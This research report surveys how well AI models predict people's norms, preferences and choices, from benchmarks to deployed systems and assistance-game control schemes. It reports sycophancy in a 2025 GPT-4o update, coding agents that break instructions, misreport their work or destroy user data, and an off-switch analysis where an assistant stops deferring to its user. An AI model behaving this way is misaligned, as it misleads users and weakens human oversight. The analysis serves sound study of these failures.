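Models appear much better at predicting what people in general think. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) compares models' estimates with ratings from 555 Americans. Each person rated the appropriateness of 50 out of 555 combinations of an action and a place, such as laughing at a job interview or crying on a bus, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's ratings were. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than 98.7% of participants, GPT-5 better than 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 better than 96.0%.

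The comparison favours the models, because they had to predict the average while the participants gave their own opinions. A participant who knows that most people disapprove of kissing at the cinema, but sees nothing wrong with it herself, is scored as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues argue that such ratings are largely people's estimates of a shared norm. That is plausible for belching in church, but less so for behaviour that people really disagree about. The study is strong evidence that models know American norms, but weak evidence that they know them better than Americans do. Some of the errors were also odd, such as GPT-4.5's predicted rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7.

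Accuracy is less even across countries. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) asked 20 models how acceptable people in 55 countries find 19 kinds of behaviour, then compared the answers with the World Values Survey. The best correlation was 0.90, for Claude 3 Opus. The average across models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western regions. Even the high figures partly reflect the models' knowledge of which acts people condemn almost everywhere, because the paper calculated them over all topics and countries together.

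Accuracy also depends on how researchers ask. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026), three of four models came closest to a country's survey answers when asked to predict what someone from there would say, rather than to play the part of that person. A model's own moral judgments are a separate question, because a model could disagree with people and still predict their views accurately. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that models' answers to a moral questionnaire differed from those of a representative human sample, and that the gap was larger for more capable models. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports only a patchy match between models' decisions on moral dilemmas and the values of people who speak the language in question.

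As with survey answers, a model that predicts only the average response can match a country's average exactly while being wrong about every person in it. Suppose half the population rates divorce at 1, never justifiable, and the other half at 10, always justifiable. A prediction of 5.5 matches the national average but is 4.5 points off for every person. If the model also predicts the averages for other topics exactly, its predictions will correlate perfectly with the national averages.

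For the woman with the letter, even her own ratings might not be enough. She could agree with her neighbour that family matters and that debts should be paid, but disagree about which comes first when her brother can't afford the full price. Evidence of how she interprets situations might help. *Taking a SEAT* (2025) found in a small experiment that a language model predicted which values a person would see in a text more accurately after reading that person's labels for the sentiment, emotions, arguments and topics in other examples. Nobody has yet shown that this works on a large scale, or that it helps to predict what a person will choose when two of their values conflict.

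## How accuracy about people grows with general capability

Each generation of models has been better at mathematics and programming than the one before. If accuracy about people rises at the same pace, many of the errors described so far will shrink without anyone working on them. Some evidence suggests that it might. Some models track beliefs with internal circuits that they also use for computer code, and GPT-5 played strategic games better than GPT-4.1. But digital twins built on GPT-5 predicted the people they were modeled on no better overall than twins built on GPT-4.1.

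### What it would mean to lag

A lag between accuracy about people and general capability could mean that models score lower on tests about people than on other tests, fall further short of the best achievable score, improve more slowly as they grow, or get scores that are only weakly related to their general capability. Models can lag in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose three models of increasing size take three tests, with invented scores.

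| Test | Small | Medium | Large | Best achievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 20 | 50 | 80 | 100 |
| Predicting people's choices | 40 | 50 | 60 | 65 |
| Recognising emotions | 84 | 80 | 85 | 100 |

The large model is closer to the highest possible score at predicting choices than in mathematics, even though its raw score is lower. It scores 60 on choices, 5 points below the maximum of 65, which is limited because people don't always choose the same way twice. In mathematics it scores 80, 20 points below the maximum of 100.

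The rate of improvement in predicting choices is just as ambiguous. Going from the medium to the large model adds 30 points in mathematics and 10 in predicting choices, but it closes 60% of the remaining gap in mathematics and 67% in predicting choices. The choice scores correlate perfectly with the mathematics scores because both rise in equal steps. The large model scores higher on recognising emotions than on mathematics, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.19, and there is little sign that a still larger model would recognise emotions better.

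Whether more capable models do better or worse can depend on the scoring rule. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had models forecast what would happen in simulated strategy games. More capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, such as whether an empire's treasury would grow (a rank correlation of 0.45). When the score covered a model's whole probability distribution over outcomes, more capable models did worse at the longest horizon (−0.42), because their high-end estimates continued a growth trend that later broke off. These forecasts were about game outcomes rather than people's minds, but studies of simulated people also differ in whether they score single answers or whole distributions.

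### SimBench

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, brought together 20 datasets of human answers, including moral dilemmas, gambles, personality questionnaires and opinion surveys, from participants in more than 130 countries. They tested 45 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model had to predict what share of a group would pick each answer. The score uses total variation distance (TVD), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares:

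S = 100 × (1 − TVD(people, model) / TVD(people, even guess)).

SimBench gives a score of 0 to an even guess, which assigns every answer the same share, and 100 to a perfect prediction. Suppose 80% of people would divert a runaway train to save lives and 20% would not. A model that predicts 60% is off by 0.2 and an even guess is off by 0.3. The model's error is two-thirds of the even guess's, so it scores 33. A model that predicts 100% is also off by 0.2, so it scores 33 too. If people split evenly, the even guess is off by 0 and this calculation would divide by zero, so SimBench divides by the even guess's average error across the whole dataset.

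Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, at 40.8 out of 100. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek R1 scored about 34.5, most models scored below 20, and ten did worse than an even guess. Models predicted stated attitudes better than choices in gambles and moral dilemmas. A second sample of people would not match the first exactly, so the highest achievable score is slightly below 100. But the samples are large, so most of the 59-point gap between the best score and 100 must be real error. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the best score today could be well above 40.8.

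Larger models generally scored higher. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each further gain of the same amount requires multiplying that number by about the same factor.

Longer reasoning has greatly improved models' mathematics but hardly changed the scores here. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at length lowered its score from 40.8 to 39.5, and raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini lifted its score from 27.8 to 29.0. Step-by-step prompts made GPT-4.1 slightly worse and left DeepSeek V3 about the same. Hu, Baumann and colleagues suspect that deliberation makes the predictions too rational, as GPT-4o's predictions about gambles were.

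For eight of the models, the researchers also compared SimBench scores with results on standard benchmarks. The correlation was 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning, 0.86 with a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.48 with competition mathematics. With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.48 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9, so these results are weak evidence that knowledge of the world helps a model predict people much more than mathematical skill does.

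### What post-training does to predictions

The SimBench results include 13 base models and their instruction-tuned versions, which had post-training to teach them to follow requests. The researchers sorted the questions by normalised entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same answer and 1 when all the answers are equally popular. Where people nearly all agreed, instruction tuning raised scores by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank as disagreement grew and disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which on a two-answer question means a split of roughly 76% to 24%. Above 0.8, the base models predicted better. The correlation between entropy and the benefit of tuning was −0.94.

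This is probably because predicting text teaches a base model to cover the whole range of views, whereas post-training pushes it towards the one answer raters like best. In a statistical breakdown, tuning directly added 6.5 points, probably by making the models follow instructions better, and took away 1.7 points by narrowing their predictions. Some of the difference could come from the method, because the researchers read the base models' predictions from the probabilities of the answer letters but had the tuned models write out percentages.

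Centaur, a Llama model trained on human choices, avoided the narrowing but scored 8.5 overall, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model. Developers do not yet have a training method that avoids the narrowing and scores as well as ordinary instruction tuning. Until they do, an assistant will probably tend to overestimate how many people share the majority view.

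### Scaling under controlled conditions

The SimBench models differ in much more than size, so their scores can't isolate the effect of scale. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, used 85 models with the same design and the same source of training text. The models had up to 12 billion parameters, and training each one took between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They had to predict three things:

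- how a demographic group in one of 17 countries or regions answered the World Values Survey, with groups defined by sex, age, education, class, religiosity and whether they lived in a town or the countryside
- the next choice of a participant in a psychology experiment, from the collection used to train Centaur
- a person's answers in the 2019 wave of *Americans' Changing Lives*, a study that began in 1986, given that person's earlier answers

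The researchers measured error by the probabilities that the models gave to what people actually said or did. They describe its relation to compute, the number of operations used in training, with a standard scaling law:

log(error) ≈ α + β × log(compute),

where β is negative if more compute reduces error. Compute explained 85% of the variation in error for the values survey, 97% for the experiments and 88% for the life histories. None of these models had any special training in social prediction, so ordinary text evidently teaches a good deal about how people answer and choose.

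These models were too small to show how lower error translates into correct predictions, so the researchers also tested 35 base models from several developers, with up to 70 billion parameters. They summarised each model's results on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming in one score, which captured 62% of the variation in those results. This score is close to what this report means by general capability, but how strongly it was related to accuracy about people varied widely between countries. It explained 60% of the variation in how well models predicted Canadians' answers, but only 8% for Myanmar and 6% for Pakistan.

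A low figure means that a model's general capability gives almost no indication of how well it will predict Pakistanis, not that every model predicts them badly. This may depend on how often a country appears in the training text. In a sample of a billion tokens, Ziems and colleagues counted 27,107 mentions of large Canadian cities and 761 of cities in Myanmar. General capability and accuracy tended to be more closely linked for countries with more mentions, with a rank correlation of 0.8, although the published counts cover only eight countries.

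Even for Canada, accuracy was most closely related to tests of common sense, with correlations of up to 0.78 in strength, and least closely to programming, at 0.38. Training a model mainly to program could therefore raise its general scores much faster than its accuracy about people.

### Experiments and lives that scale poorly

The psychology experiments varied as much as the countries did. In one, people repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs, and the best of the 35 models predicted 72% of their choices. Ziems and colleagues estimate that reaching 90% would take about 40 times more compute. But for at least a third of the experiments, they do not expect scale alone to improve accuracy.

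Error stayed flat as compute increased in only one of those experiments. In the other seven, lower error did not reliably go with more correct predictions. In a study of how people learn several tasks in succession, for example, compute explained 82% of the variation in error among the small models, but error explained only 8% of the variation in accuracy among the larger ones. A model can lower its error without making more correct predictions by becoming less confident in its wrong guesses. The flat result is also less clear-cut, because the more capable of the 35 larger models did somewhat better on that experiment.

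Risk aversion was one of the weak spots. In an experiment with risky choices, error explained just 1% of the variation in accuracy. To check whether the models had failed to understand the task, the researchers fine-tuned models of 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on the human choices. The larger models still did no better than the smaller ones on this experiment, although they did better on two control experiments. Part of the problem may be that people's attitudes to risk can change from one session to the next, which limits how accurately any model can predict their choices. Another part may be that models expect people to be more rational than they are, and training on more text of the same kind would not necessarily correct this.

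The life histories are the closest match to an assistant's situation, because the model has years of one person's answers and must predict the next ones. The best model was right 65% of the time. The researchers estimate that another five percentage points would take over 1,000 times more compute, and that accuracy would level off at about 77% however large the models became. Some of the remaining error may be impossible to eliminate, because people's lives change in ways that their earlier answers don't indicate.

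### Eighty-three times more compute

For Myanmar, the researchers made a much more hopeful estimate. They measured error on the values survey by KL divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between the actual and the predicted share of each answer. It is zero only if the prediction is perfect. The best of the 35 models had a divergence of 0.48. Taking the slope of the Myanmar scaling law, −0.25, as the fall in divergence for each tenfold increase in compute, they calculated the increase needed to bring 0.48 close to zero:

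10^(0.48 / 0.25) = 10^1.92 ≈ 83.

Developers have increased compute by more than that before, so accurate predictions for Myanmar would be achievable if the straight line continued. But the line must flatten out before 100 times the compute, where it would give a divergence of −0.02, because KL divergence can't be negative.

The scaling law itself has the right shape, because it relates the logarithm of error to the logarithm of compute, so the predicted error never reaches zero. If −0.25 is the slope in that equation, 83 times the compute would multiply the divergence by 83^−0.25, or 0.33, reducing it to 0.16. Each further halving would take 16 times as much compute.

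The calculation also takes its slope from the small, uniform models and its starting point from a larger model with a different design and different training text. The survey has sampling error too, and groups could have as few as 30 respondents. For a question with four answers, sampling error alone would produce an average divergence of about 0.05 in a group of that size, even for a model whose predictions matched the population's true views exactly.

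Some scaling laws extrapolate well. Ziems and colleagues cite one that predicted the loss of a 25-billion-parameter model to within 0.2%, extrapolating 300 times beyond the largest test run. They still advise treating their own extrapolations as rough magnitudes, and they tested only base models, whereas most people use post-trained models.

### Where larger models were no closer to people

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable benefit from scale. In the study, 12 models played computer users in 30 tests drawn from published research on security and privacy. One test checks whether people reveal more on a casual-looking website than on a professional one. All the models averaged between 50 and 64 out of 100.

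| Comparison | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Mini and the larger GPT-4.1 | 61.0 | 50.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the larger Flash | 63.6 | 58.5 |
| GPT-5 with minimal and with medium reasoning | 60.0 | 59.1 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because the scores on the benchmark's 11 tests of behaviour ignore the size of the effect in real people. Each score depends on how many times more often simulated users do something in one condition than in the other, and a simulation with no effect scores 50. If 70% of simulated users disclose information on the casual site and 50% on the professional one, the score is about 54, even if real users do exactly the same. A simulation that exaggerated the difference would score higher. The other 19 tests do compare the simulations with published human results.

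Other studies let the models choose for themselves, so they are less direct evidence of how well models predict people. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, choose between standard and premium products. Describing a purchase as a treat made every model more likely to pick the premium version, as it does with people. In people, such a description also tends to make quality matter more and price matter less. Among the ten models where this could be measured, only 26% of model-description pairs showed both changes. Neither size nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made the models choose more like people.

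Larger models can also match people more closely in one game but not in another. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested 12 small open models in classic economic experiments. In one game, each player asks for between 11 and 20 points and gets a bonus for asking for exactly one less than the other player. As the Qwen3 models grew from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, the distance between their choices and people's fell from 0.64 to 0.06. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people cooperate in about 20% to 50% of rounds, but the smallest Qwen3 model never cooperated and the three larger ones cooperated at least 85% of the time.

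A small model with the right training can beat a much larger one, at least on some measures. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the people who use chatbots. It matched human conversations on 94.0% of the behaviours checked, compared with 80.6% for Claude Opus 5. But the same model came last of six simulators in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026), with 51 out of 100, while a simulator built on Sonnet 5 came first with 70. The small model scored 82 for how well it resembled users as a population, but only 27 on a component based on how satisfied real users were with nine assistants.

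### Judging research as experts do

By autumn 2026, leading models could solve almost all the problems on some of the hardest mathematics tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models have done far worse at predicting which research will seem worth doing to experts.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick which of two research proposals AI safety researchers preferred. The researchers rated proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their ratings. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores were at least two points apart on a five-point scale. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. Claude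 Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol were close to chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time.

With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points. The gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is therefore probably real, but the ranking of the models is uncertain. Fable 5 scored higher, at 69%, on pairs whose proposals addressed different questions. When both proposals addressed the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. A reader of the forum post on *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal and that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and could not search the web, so neither had a fair chance to judge the proposals carefully.

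A model may also score low because it disagrees with the experts about the research, rather than because it mispredicts what they would say. *TASTE* cannot show whether the model or the experts were right, since nobody carried out the proposals.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models read the literature of four fields up to 2025 and write more than 90,000 research proposals, then compared these with papers from 2026. The models identified the problems and general methods that each field pursued, but rarely its concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models rated the models' ideas lowest, relative to the real papers, on their chances of success. This suggests that the models had weaker research judgment and also failed to anticipate what researchers would choose.

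### The same models on both kinds of test

The gap between 98% in mathematics and 60% on *TASTE* doesn't measure a lag, because the scores come from different models and the tests have different ceilings. A mathematics problem has one right answer, but even experts would reach only about 77% on *TASTE*. Fable 5's 60% is 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing, or 37% of the 27-point distance between guessing and expert agreement.

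Few studies give the same leading models both kinds of test. SimBench does so for eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, and the 35 base models that Ziems and colleagues compared are mostly older still. *OdysSim* (2026) covers newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. These newer models scored from 75 to 97 on three tests of tracking beliefs, but from 36 to 47 on a test of matching real people's opinions. Judging how much of this difference is due to the models' shortcomings would require knowing how well people would do on the opinions test. Researchers could find out by asking the same people again a few weeks later, as Park and colleagues did with their interviewees.

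## Evidence from systems in everyday use

In everyday use, people bring their own problems to an AI system and can lose time, data or worse when it misjudges what they want, whereas a wrong prediction about a survey answer doesn't harm the respondent. Observing everyday use also reveals mistakes that test writers didn't think to look for. But a bad outcome has at least three possible explanations: the system misunderstood the person, it understood the person but didn't use that understanding, or its training rewarded something else. In an experiment, researchers can separate these by asking the system what the person wants, telling it, or changing the reward. Someone who reads a log afterwards can seldom do any of this and has to rely on circumstantial evidence.

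### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and started restoring an earlier version the next day.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the flattery worse, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company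 blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

All of this suggests that the reward caused the sycophancy. A thumbs-up records what someone thinks of an answer at the time, and the people who tried the new version before its release seemed to like it. The results of OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour looked good too. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' reactions. OpenAI had treated immediate approval as a sign of what people would endorse later, so its own model of people was misspecified.

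GPT-4o may have flattered its users without misjudging what they wanted. Researchers could have tested this by asking it which a user would be glad of a month later, a frank answer or a flattering one. If it chose the frank answer but still wrote the flattering one, it would have predicted the user's preference correctly but learned in training to act against it. How much the thumbs signal contributed is also uncertain, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no comparison between versions trained with and without the new reward.

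### Coding agents that misread a request

Programmers tend to tell a coding agent when it has done the wrong thing, so their logs contain unusually direct evidence of misunderstanding. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish them. In sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code, developers pushed back after about 46% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%.

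The 46% includes reports that the code doesn't work, and a "correction" can come from a developer who changed their mind, so the figure is not a rate of misread intent. A small language model classified the messages, and it matched human judgments of whether a message was pushback at all only 79% of the time.

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a narrower definition. They had GPT-5.4 read 20,574 sessions, including an early release of SWE-chat, and record each time a developer objected that the agent had departed from their instructions or intentions. Every record needed supporting quotations. A second pass removed 46% of the records for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. The table gives the six most common kinds of failure.

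| What the agent did | Share of episodes | A leading cause, with its share of that row |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Did not follow a clear instruction (73.7%) |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Request left something important open (44.1%) |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Unclear from the log (48.2%) |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Unclear from the log (49.5%) |
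| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Acted before gathering enough information (41.0%) |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Expanded the scope (67.0%) |

An episode can appear in more than one row. The 27% amounts to about 4,300 cases of misread intent, or roughly one for every five sessions, although some sessions contain several. The true number is probably higher, because this count misses developers who fix the code without objecting. In sessions run from the command line, about 70% of which come from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues counted five episodes of any kind per 100 developer messages. That is a ninth of the pushback rate Baumann and colleagues report, and the difference in definitions presumably explains most of the gap.

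A person might have made many of the same misreadings. One developer asked whether a web page could have pagination. The agent added infinite scrolling, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. Another asked why slide 2 of a presentation was in landscape format. The agent took this as a complaint and changed the format, but the developer wanted every slide in landscape. The guess was reasonable, since people often ask why something is so because they want it changed, but asking the developer first would have been better.

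These cases fit the first explanation, a wrong picture of the person, but in 44% of them the request left out something important. Broken constraints look more like the second, because the developer had already said what they wanted and the agent did something else, much as models in the crisps test failed to use what they knew about Mary. Tang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that false claims of success may come from training that rewards the appearance of finished work. Their labels for causes are the least certain part of the study, since two human annotators agreed on only 65% of a sample.

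Most of these failures only made extra work for developers and reduced their trust, but in 11 episodes the damage was hard to reverse. For example, an agent helping to set up passwordless login changed the cloud configuration in a way that, according to the developer, destroyed existing users' data.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes became less frequent overall. The share involving faulty code also fell, while the share involving misread intent showed no clear trend within either editor or command-line sessions. Agents therefore seem to have improved faster at writing code than at working out what developers meant. But developers may have given agents larger and vaguer tasks as the agents improved, and the mix of agents and users also changed.

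### Feeds that predict reactions

Recommender systems choose which posts a person sees, usually by predicting how the person will react to each. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) describes a February 2023 audit of the ranking on Twitter, now X. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the first ten posts that the engagement ranking would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then saw these posts in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to be shown posts like it.

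Users rated posts from the engagement ranking slightly higher overall than posts from a chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political posts 0.18 standard deviations lower. The engagement ranking also favoured angry posts, by 0.47 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with this ranking than with a chronological one.

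Of the cases in this section, this one best fits the third explanation, because the ranking's target is public. Twitter built the ranking to predict replies, reposts and other reactions. It could predict these accurately and still show people political posts they would rather not see.

Stated preferences are an imperfect standard too. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the roughly 20 posts by each user's stated preferences, anger and partisanship fell, but mostly because posts from the other political side dropped out. Hostility towards that side stayed about the same. The pool of posts was small, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

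Users seem to see a difference between what catches their attention and what they value. Young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) distinguished posts that draw engagement from posts that an ideal feed would put first. When participants in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) set up feeds around values they had chosen, the order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking.

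*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the mismatch between X's feed and its users' values to replies. The study covered 715 American users in autumn 2024. The values they professed had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. Likes and reposts matched users' values fairly well, but replies hardly did, and among Democrats the correlation for replies was slightly negative. People sometimes reply to a post because it annoys them. X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like, so an angry reply could bring a user more posts like the one that annoyed them.

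The evidence about replies is limited. It comes from 961 reactions by 149 people, of which only about 65 were replies if the study's figure of 6.8% for reactions in general applies here. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, has since supported the explanation, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest source of "ragebait", and that boosting it 15-fold for friends' posts had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X removed much of the problem by changing what the system rewarded, without modelling anyone's values better.

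### One leaderboard and 115 users

On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. The site combines the votes into a single ranking of models. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) used an older public set of these votes to calculate a separate ranking for each of the 115 users who had voted at least 25 times. When they used Elo, a chess rating system that adjusts the scores after every vote, the personal rankings had an average correlation of 0.43 with the overall ranking. The average correlation was 0.04 when they used the Bradley-Terry formula, which fits all of a user's votes at once and which developers also use for reward models.

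Taken at face value, 0.04 means that the leaderboard tells a typical user nothing about which models they will prefer. But 20 models shared these votes, and the users had asked only 59 different questions each on average. Suppose that all users had identical tastes, and that the models' true chances of winning a vote had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. A user with 59 votes would see each model about six times, and chance alone would give a win rate based on six votes a standard deviation of about 20 points. The expected correlation between that user's win rates and the true ones would be

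15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6.

For a user with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.43. The 15-point spread is assumed but plausible, so noise could account for most of the gap between the Elo correlation and a perfect one.

The two methods used the same votes, so noise in the votes can't explain why they disagree. The Elo result shows that these users tended to agree with the consensus. Gârbacea and colleagues think Bradley-Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, but it seems more likely that the formula is unstable with so little data. For example, it has no finite best-fitting score for a model that won both of the votes it appeared in. To check, one could split each user's votes in half and rank the models separately from each half. If the low correlation reflects real tastes, the two rankings should agree.

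Some of the differences between users may well be real. Gârbacea and colleagues predicted users' personal rankings from their writing style and the topics they asked about. Compared with always predicting the average, this reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. However, they tested the predictor on 18 users and had chosen its design based on results for the same 18. A link between topics and rankings also wouldn't necessarily mean that users have different tastes. A programmer and a novelist could agree on what makes a good answer and still rank the models differently, because some models are better at code. Where tastes do differ, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled votes will miss the difference.

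### Distress and delusion

Misjudging a user matters most when the user is in danger. *DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on messages from people in crisis, including people who disclose thoughts of suicide. The models were substantially better at recognising a crisis than at responding to it, such as by calming the person and directing them to local help. This again looks like knowledge that models have but don't use, although these were test conversations, not real ones.

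The models may also recognize distress less reliably than their scores suggest. The clinicians who helped with the benchmark disagreed about whether a reply has to name the distress or can show implicitly that the assistant has noticed it, and models did especially well on the dimension affected by this disagreement. Models scored 74.2% on single messages and 68.5% on longer conversations, but the clinicians' labels for individual turns were too unreliable to show why. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) cites a preregistered study by Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, which reports that the course of a conversation makes models worse, relative to clinicians, at detecting suicidal thoughts.

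Recognition is harder to separate from response when delusions are involved. *DelusionEval* (2026) measures how chatbots behave in these cases, but a chatbot that agrees with a deluded user may have failed to recognise the delusion, or may have recognised it and agreed because training had rewarded agreement, as training apparently did for GPT-4o.

*Please Reach Out* (2026), a study of how models refer people to professional help, cites news reports of legal cases that connect ChatGPT and Google's Gemini with suicides. The plaintiffs' claims in such cases are allegations until a court has examined them. Even proof that an assistant failed might not show whether it missed the danger or noticed it and responded badly.

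## Control schemes that depend on an accurate model of human preferences

Some proposals for controlling more powerful AI systems depend on the system correctly judging what people want. A mistake could do far more harm than an assistant misjudging one letter, because the judgment can affect things like whether the system lets people stop it. The proposals differ in how accurate the system's model of people must be, whether the model has to describe one person or an average, and whether anyone would notice if the model were wrong.

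### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a machine has to serve a person's goals without being told what they are. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines this as a game in which a human and a robot receive identical payoffs, which depend on a parameter, θ (theta), that represents what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot starts with a range of possible values and narrows it by watching what the human does.

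Ordinary inverse planning treats the person as acting alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that in an assistance game the robot is a player too. The human may therefore act partly to inform it. If the woman with the letter restores her apology in capitals, she may be making a point to the assistant. An assistant that thinks she is formatting the letter for her brother will then misread her.

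*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the main attraction of assistance games. Training on human ratings rewards an assistant for fooling the raters, whereas the payoff in an assistance game depends on the person's actual goals, θ, so the assistant gains nothing by deceiving anyone. But the assistant never observes θ and has to infer it from behaviour, using a model of how people with different goals behave. The accuracy of that model limits how well the scheme works.

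### The off-switch game

The best-known result about assistance games comes from a very small one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), a robot has a plan that is worth U to a human, but does not know U. It can carry out the plan at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the plan and let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human allows the plan if U is positive and presses the switch if U is negative, so waiting yields max(U, 0). That is never less than U and never less than 0. On average, therefore,

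E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is strictly better if the robot is unsure whether U is positive or negative. It then leaves its off switch alone because doing so serves its own goal, without any separate rule about switches.

Suppose the assistant could send the woman's letter itself. Sending it would be worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so sending it at once yields 2 on average. If the assistant shows her the letter first and she always decides correctly, a bad letter never goes out and the average is 6. If she decides wrongly with probability *e*, she blocks some good letters and approves some bad ones, and the average is

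0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*.

Asking her is better than sending only if her error rate, *e*, is below 0.4. Suppose she errs 5% of the time, but the assistant believes she errs 50% of the time. It calculates that asking is worth 1, so it sends the letter and gets 2, when asking would have yielded 5.5. The assistant estimated the letter's chances correctly, so the loss comes entirely from misjudging her error rate. The opposite mistake loses less here. If she erred half the time and the assistant assumed 5%, it would ask her and get 1 instead of 2.

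The assistant's mistake is also hard to discover. Its letters turn out well 60% of the time, as it predicted. It could learn that it has underrated the woman only by seeing her decisions, and it has stopped asking for them.

If the assistant instead has confidence *p* that the letter is good, sending yields 20*p* − 10 and asking yields 10*p* − 10*e*. For any *p* above one half, asking is better exactly when *e* is less than 1 − *p*, that is, when the woman is less likely to be wrong than the assistant.

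| Assistant's confidence that the letter is good | Value of sending it at once | Value of asking, if she errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.4 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a similar condition for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

gain from deferring = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

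Here S is how steeply the human's chance of allowing the plan rises with its value, and C is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. If the human's decisions don't depend on U, S is zero and the robot has no reason to wait for them. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not give the toddler an off switch.

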